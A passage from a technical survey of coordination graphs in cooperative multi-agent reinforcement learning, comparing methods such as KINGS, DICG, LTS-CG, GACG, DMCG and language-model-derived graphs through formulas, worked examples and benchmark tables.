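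The exhaustive search used the pruned graph rather than the original, so a graph that had lost its most valuable payoffs could still reach 100%. The test therefore shows that KINGS graphs are easier to search, but not that the joint actions found on them are worth more to the team.

On the MACO benchmark, KINGS outperformed CASEC overall. Its advantage was clearest in sparse graphs on Gather, a task where five agents have to meet at the same goal. KINGS solved Gather with 40% of the edges, while CASEC failed to learn it properly with 40% and needed 70% for a similar result.

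To find out why, Järnefelt and colleagues examined the best of the CASEC teams trained with 40% of the edges. In a typical failure, two agents still had to join the others at the best goal. One of them had no edges and went to a different goal. When they chose the edges with KINGS instead, using the same trained networks, that agent went to the best goal and the team earned the full reward of 10. This is good evidence that the missing edges caused the failure, though only in one situation.

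KINGS pruned the graph to a tree in three of the six MACO tasks, removing 80% of the edges on Aloha, 87% on Sensor and 60% on Gather. On Aloha and Sensor, it took the maximum spanning tree without calculating any resistances. These two results are therefore evidence for choosing a tree by payoff variance, but not for using the resistance deficit. The researchers did not compare KINGS with SOP-CG, which also chooses trees.

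They also ran max-sum for only five rounds on every task, which is too few to guarantee an exact result on a tree with longer paths. A tree of 15 agents can have a path of 14 edges, and KINGS does not limit path length. It favors graphs with a high Kirchhoff index, the sum of the effective resistances between all pairs of agents. For ten agents, the index is 9 for the complete graph, 81 for a star and 165 for a chain, so a high index can mean long paths as well as few cycles.

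On Hallway, KINGS's final score stayed steady until 70% of the edges had been removed, but both methods learned more slowly with fewer edges. On Aloha and Sensor, the difference between the two methods shrank as the graphs became denser.

The form of the payoffs may also have affected the scores. For MACO, all the graph-based methods computed each payoff as the sum of the two agents' utilities and a learned remainder, and Järnefelt and colleagues found that this seemed to have a strong effect on learning. With this sum, one agent's strong preference for an action also raises the payoff variance of all its edges, as with the one-sided payoffs described earlier, so those edges can be kept in place of others where coordination matters more.

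Pruning made decisions slower. The table gives the time for 1,000 decisions on Hallway, where CASEC and KINGS removed half of the 66 edges.

| Method | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Deep Coordination Graphs, all edges | 2.2 |
| CASEC | 2.5 |
| KINGS, one batch | 2.9 |
| KINGS, two batches | 3.1 |
| KINGS, three batches | 3.4 |

KINGS took 32% to 55% longer than the complete graph. With fewer batches, the team learned slightly more slowly but reached about the same final performance.

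On the two StarCraft maps where teams without a graph had also performed strongly, KINGS did better than CASEC when both had the same share of edges removed. KINGS therefore tolerates pruning better, but the results do not show that a team needs its edges on these maps.

### Acting in order

A separate line of work avoids the joint search by letting agents act one after another. Each agent sees the actions that certain earlier agents have already chosen. An *action dependency graph* records who sees whose action. Its edges have a direction and never form a loop, since otherwise two agents could end up waiting for each other. If $P_i$ is the set of agents whose actions agent *i* sees, the probability of a joint action is

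$$\pi(a \mid s) = \prod_i \pi_i(a_i \mid s, a_{P_i}).$$

In *Context-Aware Bayesian Network Actor-Critic Methods for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Chen and Zhang (2023) trained a neural network to choose these dependencies in each situation. They removed more dependencies as training went on, and could remove all of them by the end so that the agents no longer had to communicate. They also proved, under certain assumptions, that learning with any fixed dependency graph converges to a Nash equilibrium, a joint policy that no agent can improve by changing its own policy alone. Such a policy can still be far from the best one, which they could guarantee only if every agent saw the actions of all earlier agents.

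*Action Dependency Graphs for Globally Optimal Coordinated Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, Tang and Jing, 2025) showed that fewer dependencies can be enough if the team knows its payoff graph. In the paper's example, three agents form a chain 1–2–3. The team earns 2 if all play 0 and 1.2 if all play 1. In either case, no agent gains by changing only its own action, so independent agents can get stuck at 1.2.

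Now suppose agent 2 sees agent 1's action and copies it, and agent 3 does the same with agent 2. If agent 1 switches to 0, the others follow and the team earns 2, so agent 1 has a reason to switch. But if agent 2 sees the actions of both agents 1 and 3, the team can still get stuck, because when agent 1 switches, agent 3 does not see the change and keeps playing 1. Both graphs have two dependencies, but only the first guarantees the best result.

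### Which actions an agent has to see

The general condition is that agent *i* sees the action of every earlier agent that shares a payoff edge with *i* or with any agent that acts after *i*. In the chain, if the middle agent acts last, it has to see the actions of both end agents, and the second end agent to act has to see the action of the first. The graph that got stuck lacks this dependency between the two end agents.

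Ding and colleagues assume that, given the other agents' policies, each agent's policy is the best response to every combination of actions it might see, even those that never occur in practice. They work backwards from the last agent to prove that the joint policy is optimal under this assumption.

1. The last agent sees every action that affects its payoffs, so it always makes the best choice.
2. Suppose that all agents after agent *k* respond in the best possible way to whatever the earlier agents have done. Agent *k* sees every earlier action that affects its own payoffs or theirs. The remaining payoffs involve only earlier agents, so agent *k* cannot change them. Its best response therefore also maximizes the team's total, given what earlier agents have chosen.
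3. Repeating this argument back to the first agent shows that the team always takes the greedy joint action for its own value function. A policy with this property in every state satisfies the equation for the optimal Q-function, so no other policy can do better.

Variable elimination makes its final choices in the same way, with each agent responding to the choices of earlier agents, but it uses tables where this method uses learned policies. In both, the order of the agents determines the size of the problem, and finding the best order is NP-complete. Ding and colleagues fill the order greedily from last place to first, each time choosing the agent that leaves the fewest earlier actions to see.

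The condition is stricter than necessary. If the payoff graph is a tree whose central agent has three arms of two agents each, the condition requires at least one agent to see two actions, whatever order the agents act in. But seeing one action each would be enough if they acted from the centre outwards.

The guarantee also assumes that every agent sees the full state and that the team's value splits exactly over the edges of a known payoff graph. The value splits this way, for example, when the rewards and the next-state probabilities are both sums of terms that each depend on two agents' actions. The published version, *Sparse Action-Dependent Policy Iteration under Coordination Structures* (Ding, Tang and Jing, 2026), describes the structural conditions as a reliable design principle for deep reinforcement learning as well, a claim that the 2025 experiments only partly support.

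### Games, traffic lights and StarCraft

The first experiments used single-step games on stars, rings, trees and meshes, with payoffs designed to make independent learners settle on a suboptimal joint action. In the ring game, five agents earn 5 if they all choose action 0. No agent can gain by switching alone, but the best joint action earns 14.1. Teams with sparse or full dependencies always found the best joint action, while teams without dependencies often settled on a worse one. Each learning step took longer with full dependencies.

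The second test was a simulated three-by-three grid of traffic lights. The payoff graph joined neighbouring intersections, with 12 of the 36 possible edges. The condition required 20 of the 36 possible dependencies, and no more than three for any light. But each light still had to wait for the one before it, so the nine lights needed nine turns, as many as with full dependencies.

Teams with either kind of dependency graph learned faster than teams without one, but their final performance was only slightly better. Ding and colleagues suggest that the agents controlling the lights observed too little of the traffic to make full use of each other's actions.

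The correct payoff graph for the StarCraft map MMM2 was unknown, so the researchers invented one. QMIX with the resulting sparse dependencies beat ordinary QMIX, which beat QMIX with full dependencies. The optimality guarantee does not apply to an invented graph, so the more likely explanation for the sparse version's advantage is that policies with fewer inputs need less experience to learn.

Deep Coordination Graphs did worse with the invented edges than with all edges. Ding and colleagues suggest that max-sum becomes less accurate as edges are removed, but Järnefelt and colleagues found that it became more accurate with fewer edges on random graphs, as Kok and Vlassis had in 2006. The invented graph may instead have left out important payoffs.

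### How many dependencies a team can learn

A theoretical result also suggests that dense dependencies are harder to learn. In *Natural Policy Gradient for Bayesian Network Policies in Markov Potential Games*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give an upper bound on how far a team remains from a Nash equilibrium after a given amount of training. The bound contains the factor $1/\nu^{\kappa}$, where ν is the lowest probability that any agent gives to an action and κ is the largest number of actions that any agent sees. If ν is 5%, the factor is 8,000 when κ is 3 and about $1.6 \times 10^{18}$ when κ is 14. Actual learning may be much faster than this worst case.

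*Correlated Policy Optimization in Multi-Agent Subteams* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2026) limits the number of dependencies by dividing agents into subteams. Each agent sees the actions of all earlier members of its subteam, and there are no dependencies between subteams. Learning comes close to the best policy if rewards and state changes split almost exactly over the subteams. Smaller subteams speed up learning in theory but usually make this split less accurate.

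The method forms subteams by starting with single agents and repeatedly merging the two groups with the highest average dependency score, until it has used a fixed number of edges. A person defines the scores, which in the experiments depended on the distance between agents. The experiments also compared the method with random graphs under the same edge limit, which separates the effect of which edges are chosen from the effect of how many there are.

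In a game with 15 predators and at most 50 of the 105 possible dependencies, the distance-based subteams did best and full dependencies did worst. Random dependencies did about as well as none. On Aloha, the distance-based and full graphs learned fastest, but all four kinds of team ended with similar results.

Gupta and colleagues take the opposite approach with action-graph policies, which connect every possible action of each agent to every possible action of the others. The agents exchange information over this graph and then act at the same time, so they don't need to act in a set order. In one test, each of six agents received a private number, and only the two with the highest numbers had to act. The agents succeeded 95.7% of the time, compared with 23% to 45% for other methods. Without connections between agents, performance fell to about the level of independent learners. But the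 connections also carry the private numbers, and an agent that knows all six can work out whether to act, so the test does not separate the benefit of linking actions from the benefit of sharing observations.

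## Graphs computed from observations, history and text (2020 to 2026)

CASEC, SOP-CG and KINGS all estimate a payoff table for every pair of agents before dropping any edges. Other methods compute the edges directly from what the agents observe. Most of them build information graphs, in which an edge passes one agent's observations to another and each agent then chooses its own action.

Li, Gupta and colleagues (2021) proposed an early method of this kind, DICG, in *Deep Implicit Coordination Graphs for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*. They wanted the graph to change with the situation and to be learned by gradient descent along with everything else. An edge that is either present or absent is hard to learn this way because a slight change in the network's parameters usually leaves it unchanged, so there is no gradient to follow. DICG instead gives every pair of agents a weight between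 0 and 1.

### Attention weights as edges

At every time step, DICG combines the agents' observations as follows.

1. All agents use the same encoder, a network that turns agent *i*'s observation into an embedding $e_i$. This is a list of *d* numbers, with *d* set to 64 or 128 in the experiments.
2. An attention module scores how relevant agent *j* is to agent *i*, using a learned matrix $W_a$. A softmax then turns agent *i*'s scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

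$$\mu_{ij} = \frac{\exp(e_i^\top W_a e_j)}{\sum_k \exp(e_i^\top W_a e_k)}.$$

3. The weights fill a matrix *M* with one row and one column per agent. It takes the place of an adjacency matrix, which would have a 1 for every edge and a 0 for every missing edge. Agents also give weight to themselves.
4. In a graph convolution, each agent takes the weighted average of all the embeddings, multiplies it by a learned matrix $W_c$ and applies the tanh function, which keeps the result between −1 and 1. If the rows of *H* are the agents' current features, the new features are $\tanh(M H W_c)$. Li and colleagues used two such layers in the predator-prey and StarCraft experiments.
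5. Each agent adds the result to its original embedding.

For example, suppose three agents have the one-number embeddings 1, 2 and −1, and both $W_a$ and $W_c$ equal 1. Agent 1's scores for agents 1, 2 and 3 are then 1, 2 and −1, and the softmax turns them into weights of 0.260, 0.705 and 0.035. The weighted average is 0.260 · 1 + 0.705 · 2 − 0.035 · 1 ≈ 1.64. The update adds the tanh of this average, about 0.93, to agent 1's embedding, which changes from 1 to about 1.93.

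The weights depend on direction. Agent 1 gives agent 2 a weight of 0.705, but agent 2's scores are 2, 4 and −2, so it gives agent 1 a weight of only 0.12.

Agent 3 still has a little influence on agent 1, because a softmax never returns exactly zero. Every DICG graph is therefore complete. Deleting all weights below some threshold would make the graph sparse, but the networks would then receive combinations of observations they had not trained on. Zhang and Lesser's sensor teams performed much worse when they chose their partners only after training.

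### A graph for acting or only for training

Li and colleagues used the combined embeddings in two ways. In DICG-CE, the embeddings go into the *actor*, the network that chooses each agent's action, so the agents have to share their embeddings at every step. In DICG-DE, the embeddings go into the *critic*, which estimates how well the team will do from its current situation. During training, PPO compares the team's results with this estimate to determine which actions to make more likely. The critic isn't needed after training, so each agent then acts on its own observations and no edges remain.

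Li and colleagues first tested DICG on a version of Böhmer and colleagues' hunting task, comparing it with two teams that had no graph. In one team, each agent used only its own observations, and in the other, a single network received all the observations joined into one list. All the teams trained with PPO.

Without a penalty for lone capture attempts, the two teams without a graph performed about equally well but took longer than DICG to capture all the prey. As the penalty grew, only DICG reached the best result reliably and quickly. Agents with only their own observations approached it more slowly and ended below it. The team with joined observations earned a positive return only when there was no penalty.

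DICG's success does not necessarily contradict the earlier argument that sharing information is not enough to prevent relative overgeneralization, because other features of the experiment also helped the agents keep trying to catch prey. Each step reduced the reward by 0.1, so a team that avoided its prey kept losing reward, and PPO's training objective favoured varied actions. Agents without a graph performed almost as well as DICG, whereas Böhmer and colleagues' value-based agents without edges had failed completely at larger penalties.

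The table gives win rates on three StarCraft maps and success rates in a traffic simulation, all averaged over five training runs. In the simulation, cars follow set routes, see only one cell around them and must avoid collisions.

| Task | Agents | No graph | Joined observations | Graph in actor | Graph in critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft, 8m_vs_9m | 8 | 65% | 42% | 72% | 87% |
| StarCraft, 3s_vs_5z | 3 | 94% | 0% | 96% | 99% |
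| StarCraft, 6h_vs_8z | 6 | 0% | 0% | 9% | 0% |
| Traffic, easy | up to 5 | 90.2% | 97.7% | 98.1% | 95.6% |
| Traffic, medium | up to 10 | 81.3% | 0% | 80.5% | 90.8% |
| Traffic, hard | up to 20 | 69.4% | 0% | 22.8% | 82.2% |

The graph was most useful in the critic. When up to 20 cars used it in the actor instead, their success rate was 22.8%, far below that of cars without a graph. A dense information graph can therefore hurt performance, probably because each car's input includes the observations of many cars that it will never meet. GA-Comm, an earlier method that first selects which agents should communicate, reached 82.3% in the same setting. But it was trained on gradually harder traffic, so its sparser graph may not explain the difference.

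Li and colleagues also report that on the first two StarCraft maps, DICG beat Deep Coordination Graphs, which won 55% and 85% of games. Agents trained with PPO and no graph also beat Deep Coordination Graphs, so much of the difference probably comes from the learning algorithm.

### What the weights measure

In an ablation in the hard traffic setting, the success rate was 82.2% with learned weights, 72.0% when every car gave all cars equal weight in the critic, and 69.4% without a graph. Most of the gain therefore came from giving some agents more weight than others, even though no edge disappeared.

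But a high weight means only that one agent's features draw heavily on the other's observations. The two agents may not need to choose their actions together. In the hunting task, two predators next to the same prey have to match their actions, but they gain nothing from sharing their positions because they can already see each other. By contrast, in Böhmer and colleagues' variation with an indicator in one corner, a predator far from that corner needed to know what another could see there, even if the two would never hunt together.

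Each agent's weights also sum to 1, so a teammate's weight can fall because another agent has become more relevant. An edge's payoff variance, by contrast, depends only on that edge's own payoffs.

Li and colleagues examined the weights in the hunting task and found that predators gave more weight to distant teammates as the penalty for lone attempts rose, which they interpret as a greater need to form groups. They also trained a small network to predict one predator's action from another's embedding, and its accuracy improved when it used the embedding from after the graph convolution. This shows that the graph passed on useful information, but the test would give the same result if the predators shared what they saw without coordinating any better.

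### Edges inferred from past observations

DICG rebuilds its graph from the latest observations. Duan, Lu and Xuan (2024), in *Inferring Latent Temporal Sparse Coordination Graph for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a longer history contains more information about how agents behave. Their method, LTS-CG, uses that history to determine which edges exist and the current observations to determine each edge's weight.

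1. A convolution over time, followed by another layer, summarizes each agent's sequence of past observations.
2. A second network takes the summaries of agents *i* and *j* and gives the pair a probability $\theta_{ij}$ of having an edge.
3. The team draws a sparse graph at random from these probabilities.
4. An attention module like DICG's divides each agent's weight among its neighbours in this graph, based on what the agents see now.
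5. The agents exchange information through a graph convolution. Each agent then chooses its action from its own values, which QMIX combines into the team's value during training.

An ordinary random draw would block the gradient, so the team uses the Gumbel trick:

$$A_{ij} = \operatorname{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{\log\frac{\theta_{ij}}{1-\theta_{ij}} + g_1 - g_2}{s}\right).$$

Here $g_1$ and $g_2$ are random numbers from a Gumbel distribution, and *s* is a temperature that controls how close the result is to 0 or 1. If $\theta_{ij}$ is 0.8, the logarithm is about 1.39. With *s* = 0.1 and a noise difference $g_1 - g_2$ of −0.5, the result is 0.9999, so the edge is present. With a noise difference of −2, it is 0.002, so the edge is almost absent. The noise difference is above −1.39 in 80% of draws, which matches the intended edge probability of 0.8. The formula is smooth, so gradient descent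 can still adjust $\theta_{ij}$.

Two extra training objectives make the graph informative. In *Predict-Future*, the agents use their observations and the information they receive along the edges to predict what each of them will observe next. *Infer-Present* averages the agents' features after they exchange information, then compares the result with the full state of the game, which is available during training. The training loss adds both errors to the usual prediction error.

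Neither objective directly rewards removing an edge, and nobody sets the number of edges in advance. If the average edge probability is 0.3, the graph will lack about 70% of its possible edges on average. Duan and colleagues do not report how sparse their teams' graphs became, so readers cannot tell from the results how performance depends on sparsity. Both objectives also favour edges that carry information, but these edges may not join agents whose actions affect each other's value.

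### Where the savings come from

The computation required by a payoff-based method grows with $A^2N^2$ for *N* agents with *A* actions each. Duan and colleagues estimate that calculating the LTS-CG graph takes on the order of $TN^2$ operations, where *T* is the length of the history. By this count, when each agent has 13 actions, LTS-CG requires less computation as long as the history is shorter than 169 steps.

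The table gives the time each method took to run one million training steps on StarCraft maps with 8, 10 and 25 agents, and the graphics card memory it used.

| Method | 8 agents | 10 agents | 25 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| QMIX, no graph | 2.7 h, 1.3 GB | 6.8 h, 1.5 GB | 7.3 h, 1.9 GB |
| Deep Coordination Graphs | 11.3 h, 1.6 GB | 11.6 h, 2.4 GB | 18.8 h, 13.4 GB |
| CASEC | 9.5 h, 6.4 GB | 10.1 h, 10.6 GB | over 48 GB |
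| SOP-CG, trees | 13.9 h, 2.5 GB | 19.5 h, 4.2 GB | over 7 days, 25.4 GB |
| DICG | 7.3 h, 1.6 GB | 7.8 h, 2.0 GB | 8.9 h, 3.4 GB |
| LTS-CG | 5.6 h, 3.2 GB | 8.8 h, 4.5 GB | 10.4 h, 11.9 GB |

Sparse payoff graphs did not need fewer computing resources than complete ones at larger team sizes. CASEC ran out of memory with 25 agents, and SOP-CG took about 12 times as long per thousand steps as Deep Coordination Graphs. Both sparse methods still have to estimate payoffs for every pair of agents.

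LTS-CG is faster than the payoff methods mainly because it doesn't compute payoffs, not because its graph is sparse. DICG keeps every edge, yet it took less time than LTS-CG on the two larger maps and used less memory on all three.

### Does the sampled graph coordinate better?

Duan and colleagues tested LTS-CG on six StarCraft maps with five training runs each. It learned faster than the other graph-based methods early in training and matched or beat them later. On two larger maps with 25 and 27 agents, QMIX did better than Deep Coordination Graphs and DICG, but LTS-CG still performed well. Teams without edges between agents often succeed in StarCraft, so a well-chosen information graph may help there mostly by showing units what their allies see.

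The comparison with CASEC may be unfair. Duan and colleagues gave its sparseness loss a weight of 0.3, which is 3,000 times the 0.0001 that Wang and colleagues had used. The larger weight penalizes variation in the payoffs much more heavily, even where a pair of agents needs to coordinate.

LTS-CG also did well on Gather and on Tag, the chasing game described earlier. When Duan and colleagues enlarged Tag from 10 agents chasing 3 opponents to 20 chasing 5, Deep Coordination Graphs performed much worse, and neither CASEC nor SOP-CG finished training within seven days.

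Experiments that changed one part of LTS-CG at a time give more direct evidence. On two StarCraft maps, agents did better with graphs inferred from histories, even without the two extra objectives, than with dense or sparse graphs computed from single observations. In another test on the same maps, agents did better with the sampled sparse graph than with a dense graph that used all the weights. Duan and colleagues suggest that irrelevant messages distract the agents in the dense version.

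The LTS-CG experiments did not include random graphs with the same number of edges. Sampling also adds random noise, which can keep a network from relying too heavily on any one input. The result supports sampling a sparse graph over using a dense one, but it doesn't show that LTS-CG picked the right edges.

The extra objectives also improved results. On the map 8m_vs_9m, the win rate was highest when each objective had a weight of 10, and it fell when the weights rose to 50. Duan and colleagues acknowledge that finding a good weight for a new task takes a lot of work.

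They also looked at the graph during one battle between mixed armies. At the start, all the agents gave each other high weights. When three units went into combat and the others waited, the agents split into two blocks, with most of their edges inside each block. Later, two units died and lost most of their edges. These changes make sense, although the last is to be expected because dead units have nothing to contribute.

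*TIGER-MARL* (Gupta, Twardecka and colleagues, 2026) also uses history, but models how relations among agents change over time. *TACTIC*, described earlier, combines history with payoff variance.

### Composing several graphs

These methods all represent at most one kind of relation between each pair of agents. Deep meta coordination graphs (DMCG), presented by Gupta and colleagues at AAMAS 2026, start from several *base graphs*, each meant to represent a different type of interaction. They also account for indirect relations, as when one drone changes its route and a second drone's response affects a third.

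A composition layer takes a weighted average of the base graphs, with learned weights that add up to 1. Multiplying the matrices from several layers then produces a *meta coordination graph*:

$$A_M = \prod_{\ell=1}^{L} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \alpha_k^{(\ell)} A_k,$$

where $A_k$ is the matrix of base graph *k*, $\alpha_k^{(\ell)}$ is its weight in layer ℓ, *K* is the number of base graphs and *L* the number of layers. The team builds several meta coordination graphs in parallel, each with its own weights.

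For example, one base graph might be the chain 1–2–3 and another might connect each agent only to itself. If two layers both give each graph a weight of one half, agent 1's row in the product is 0.5 for itself, 0.5 for agent 2 and 0.25 for agent 3. This connects agents 1 and 3, which neither base graph joins. DMCG then adds 1 to each agent's connection to itself and divides the row by its total. Agent 1's new features therefore give a weight of 67% to its own observation, 22% to agent 2's and 11% to agent 3's.

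These features replace the raw observations in a Deep Coordination Graph. DMCG uses an information graph to prepare the inputs and keeps a complete payoff graph to choose actions.

By default, the base graphs are also complete, which limits what the composition can learn. In the published equations, training adjusts the weights of the base graphs but not their individual edges, and any weighted average of identical complete graphs is the same complete graph. Including a graph of self-connections changes only how much weight an agent gives its own observation relative to those of its teammates. Every agent would then weight all its teammates equally, and only the payoffs could distinguish one partner from another.

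Gupta and colleagues compared this default with sparse base graphs on Gather. Agents learned fastest and won most often with complete base graphs. A mixture of complete and sparse graphs came next, ahead of lines, stars or cycles alone. Complete graphs may suit Gather because they let the agents that know the best goal tell everyone else at once.

The main experiments used four MACO tasks and four training runs per method. The baselines were VDN, QMIX, Deep Coordination Graphs, DICG, CASEC, Non-Linear Coordination Graphs, VAST (a method based on subteams) and GACG (which draws edges from a learned distribution that takes groups into account). For each of four methods, the table shows the best score and the hours of training needed to reach it.

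| Task | Agents | DMCG | Deep Coordination Graphs | DICG | CASEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gather, games won | 5 | 98% (9 h) | 78% (1.5 h) | 97% (2.5 h) | 67% (5 h) |
| Disperse, return | 12 | −1.4 (15 h) | −2.0 (5 h) | −0.4 (1 h) | −1.8 (1.5 h) |
| Pursuit, prey caught | 10 | 4.6 (24 h) | 4.4 (12 h) | 0 (8 h) | 3.5 (4 h) |
| Hallway, games won | 12 | 99% (30 h) | 98% (14 h) | 82% (3 h) | 5% (5 h) |

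DMCG did best on Pursuit and Hallway, though only slightly better than Deep Coordination Graphs. On Disperse, DICG and GACG scored higher, and on Gather, Non-Linear Coordination Graphs won 99%. DMCG's clearer advantage on Gather was that it reached its best result in 180,000 episodes, compared with 800,000 for DICG. But each DMCG episode required so much computation that DICG still finished in less than a third of the time.

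For a comparison on Pursuit, Gupta and colleagues combined DICG with QMIX instead of PPO. Its agents caught no prey, while those using Deep Coordination Graphs caught 4.4 of the five on average. Payoffs on the edges were enough to overcome the penalty for lone attempts, but sharing observations through attention was not. The result suggests that PPO contributed to DICG's earlier success at hunting.

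CASEC's result on Hallway is weaker evidence about sparse graphs. Wang and colleagues had reached a success rate of nearly 100% with half the edges removed, so CASEC's settings or training time in the new comparison probably did not suit the task.

Gupta and colleagues also tested whether DMCG was better only because its networks were larger. DMCG still did better on Gather when Deep Coordination Graphs and DICG had a similar number of parameters. Using a single composition layer in DMCG sharply reduced its performance. These results are evidence that the composition helps, but not that it finds particular partners for each agent.

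### Asking a language model for the graph

A team's graph could also come from a source with prior knowledge of the task. In *Do LLM-derived graph priors improve multi-agent coordination?*, Gupta, Kannan and Prasanna (2026) ask a large language model which agents should coordinate. The method has four steps, which it runs at the start of each episode.

1. A function written by hand for each task turns every agent's observation into a short description, such as a scout near the northern boundary that sees two enemies.
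2. The language model receives a description of the task and of all the agents' observations. It returns a matrix with a number between 0 and 1 for each pair, where a higher number means a greater need to coordinate. The prompt contains no worked examples.
3. The program makes the matrix symmetric, divides each row by its total and adds 1 to each agent's connection to itself.
4. A graph convolution uses the matrix to combine the agents' observations, and the agents learn to act with QMIX. The graph stays fixed until the next episode.

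Experience never changes the graph, although Gupta and colleagues call it a prior. Training adjusts how the agents use the information they receive, but the language model does not learn from the rewards.

The third step also discards the overall size of the language model's scores, because it divides each agent's scores by their total. If an agent has scores of 0.8 and 0.2 for two teammates and 0 for itself, they stay the same, but teammate scores of 0.08 and 0.02 would also become 0.8 and 0.2. The graph therefore cannot show that an agent has little need of its teammates.

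Two of the four test tasks, Speaker-Listener and Reference, have only two agents. In Speaker-Listener, one agent knows the destination and has to guide the other there. In Reference, each agent knows only the other's destination. In both tasks, if the language model leaves each agent's score for itself at 0, any positive score between the two agents becomes 1. The language model can therefore affect the graph only through the agents' scores for themselves or by giving the pair a score of 0.

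The other two tasks are Push, in which agents move a heavy object together, and Adversary, in which they try to reach a landmark while an opponent chases them. The table gives final returns averaged over five training runs of two million steps. Higher returns are better.

| Method | Push | Speaker-Listener | Reference | Adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent learners | −10.9 | −27.8 | −37.0 | 32.1 |
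| VDN | −13.7 | −27.9 | −39.6 | 15.2 |
| QMIX | −12.8 | −18.6 | −29.9 | 6.4 |
| Deep Coordination Graphs | −8.6 | −21.2 | −28.2 | 38.8 |
| DICG | −10.2 | −23.2 | −35.1 | 34.3 |
| Language model's graph, best of five models | −8.3 | −16.9 | −34.4 | 62.9 |
| Language model's graph, worst of five models | −19.0 | −20.8 | −45.1 | 59.6 |

With the best language model, the method earned the highest return on three tasks. Its leads on Push and Speaker-Listener were no larger than the variation between training runs. Gupta and colleagues describe the method as the runner-up on Reference, but QMIX also outperformed it.

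Gupta and colleagues tested five small open models with between 0.5 and 3 billion parameters. Qwen2.5-1.5B gave the best results on all four tasks, and the main comparison uses only this model. The choice matters on Push, where none of the other four models matched Deep Coordination Graphs. The 3-billion-parameter model from the same family did worse than the 1.5-billion version on every task. They suggest that the larger model may have produced less consistent matrices.

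The large gain on Adversary is hard to attribute to the graph. If the quality of the graph caused the gain, weaker graphs should have reduced it, but graphs from all five models gave results between 59.6 and 62.9. This includes the smallest model, whose graphs gave the worst results of any method on Push and Reference. Another possible cause is the network that combines the agents' observations before QMIX uses them.

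The experiment cannot show that a language model chooses better edges than chance, because it does not include a complete or random graph in the same network as a control. Deep Coordination Graphs and DICG cannot serve as these controls, since they differ from the new method in more than their edges.

The results on Push show a risk of supplying edges from outside. With the smallest model's graphs, the team earned −19.0, compared with −12.8 for QMIX without a graph. A method that learns its edges can give a useless one less weight as the team gains experience, but this team had to use whatever graph it received at the start of each episode. However, a supplied graph does not depend on the team's own early estimates, so inaccurate payoff estimates cannot lead to bad edges as they can in CASEC. Starting with the language model's graph and letting the rewards adjust its weights could combine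 both advantages, but Gupta and colleagues did not test this.

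## Edges drawn from a learned distribution (2024 to 2026)

LTS-CG draws each edge separately, but agents that move as a unit may need all of their edges or none of them. In *Group-Aware Coordination Graph for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Duan, Lu and Xuan (2024) proposed GACG, which builds an information graph by drawing the whole set of edges jointly from one distribution, so that edges can depend on each other.

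### Edges that rise and fall together

At every time step, GACG goes through four steps.

1. An attention network scores each pair of agents from their current observations. The score $\mu_{ij}$ is the average weight of their edge.
2. A second network looks at each agent's last few observations and puts agents with similar ones in the same group. A person sets the number of groups.
3. The team draws all the edge weights at once from a multivariate Gaussian distribution. This has a mean for each edge and a covariance for each pair of edges, which determines how far the two rise and fall together.
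4. The agents then exchange information and choose their actions as in LTS-CG.

The covariances come from a matrix *M*, which has a 1 for every pair of agents in the same group and a 0 for every other pair. With the entries of *M* written as one long list, vec(*M*), the distribution is

$$e \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu, \Sigma), \qquad \Sigma = \operatorname{vec}(M)\operatorname{vec}(M)^\top.$$

Duan and colleagues want two edges to depend on each other if all their agents belong to one group, and to be independent otherwise. But their formula gives two edges a covariance of 1 whenever each lies inside some group, even if the groups differ. Sampling from this distribution amounts to drawing a single random number *z* and adding it to every edge inside a group.

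For example, suppose the groups are {1, 2} and {3, 4}, and the mean weights are 0.5 for edge 1–2, 0.2 for edge 3–4 and 0.4 for edge 1–3. The weights are then 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4 if *z* is 0.3, and 0.2, −0.1 and 0.4 if *z* is −0.3. The weights inside the two groups always rise and fall together, and the weight between the groups never varies. A separate random number for each group would match the stated aim.

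A Gaussian draw is almost never exactly zero, so the distribution alone does not remove edges. Duan and colleagues wrote in 2026 that GACG uses a fixed threshold to decide which edges exist. The 2024 GACG paper does not report what share of edges the agents removed.

GACG also has a *group-distance loss*, meant to make agents behave alike within a group and differently between groups. It is the average difference in behaviour between groups divided by the average difference within them. The printed formula adds this ratio to a loss that training minimizes, which would have the opposite effect. If the difference is 0.6 between groups and 0.2 within them, the ratio is 3, and training would lower it by making the groups more alike. Duan and colleagues report that the loss separated the groups as intended, so their code probably differs from the printed formula.

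The GACG paper tests its method on six StarCraft maps, with five training runs each, against QMIX, Deep Coordination Graphs, DICG, CASEC and VAST. GACG learned quickly and reached high win rates on all six maps. On two of them, every method ended with about the same win rate.

Duan and colleagues also tested replacements for the distribution on two maps. The full Gaussian did better than independent Gaussian edges and attention weights with no randomness. Independent on-or-off edges beat attention on one map and lost to it on the other. Linking the edges therefore seems to have helped. But if the program follows the printed formula, the benefit came from noise shared by all edges inside groups, not from the dependencies they describe.

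Two groups worked best, both on a map with two types of unit and on a map with one type. Teams with no groups, or with every agent in its own group, did worse. A history of 10 steps gave the best groups, while 20 steps did little better than one step.

### Traffic lights that choose whom to listen to

GACG can connect any two agents, but traffic lights in a city may be able to communicate only with the lights at the next junctions, and there may be no central computer with data from the whole network. *Bayesian Ego-graph Inference for Networked Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Duan, Lu and Xuan, 2025) introduces BayesG, a method in which each light learns which of its neighbours to use information from. An ego-graph is the part of the network around one agent.

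Traffic light *i* uses data from neighbour *j* with probability $q_{ij}$. At each step, it samples a mask of ones and zeros from these probabilities and excludes every neighbour with a zero. Graph networks then combine the remaining neighbours' traffic readings, recent behaviour and action probabilities, and the light uses the result to choose its next signal.

Duan and colleagues treat the choice of mask as a problem of Bayesian inference: given what a light has experienced, how probable is it that each mask is the right one? The exact answer is too hard to compute. *Variational inference* replaces it with a simpler distribution, here a separate probability for each link, and adjusts that distribution to fit as well as possible. Each light maximizes

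$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[-\mathcal{L}_{\text{policy}}\big] - \sum_{j} \mathrm{KL}\big(q_{ij} \,\|\, \lambda\big).$$

The first term is the usual training objective for the light's policy, averaged over the masks it might draw. In the second, λ is the *prior*, the probability of listening before the light has learned anything. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution is from another, and it is zero if they are the same. For a link that is either on or off,

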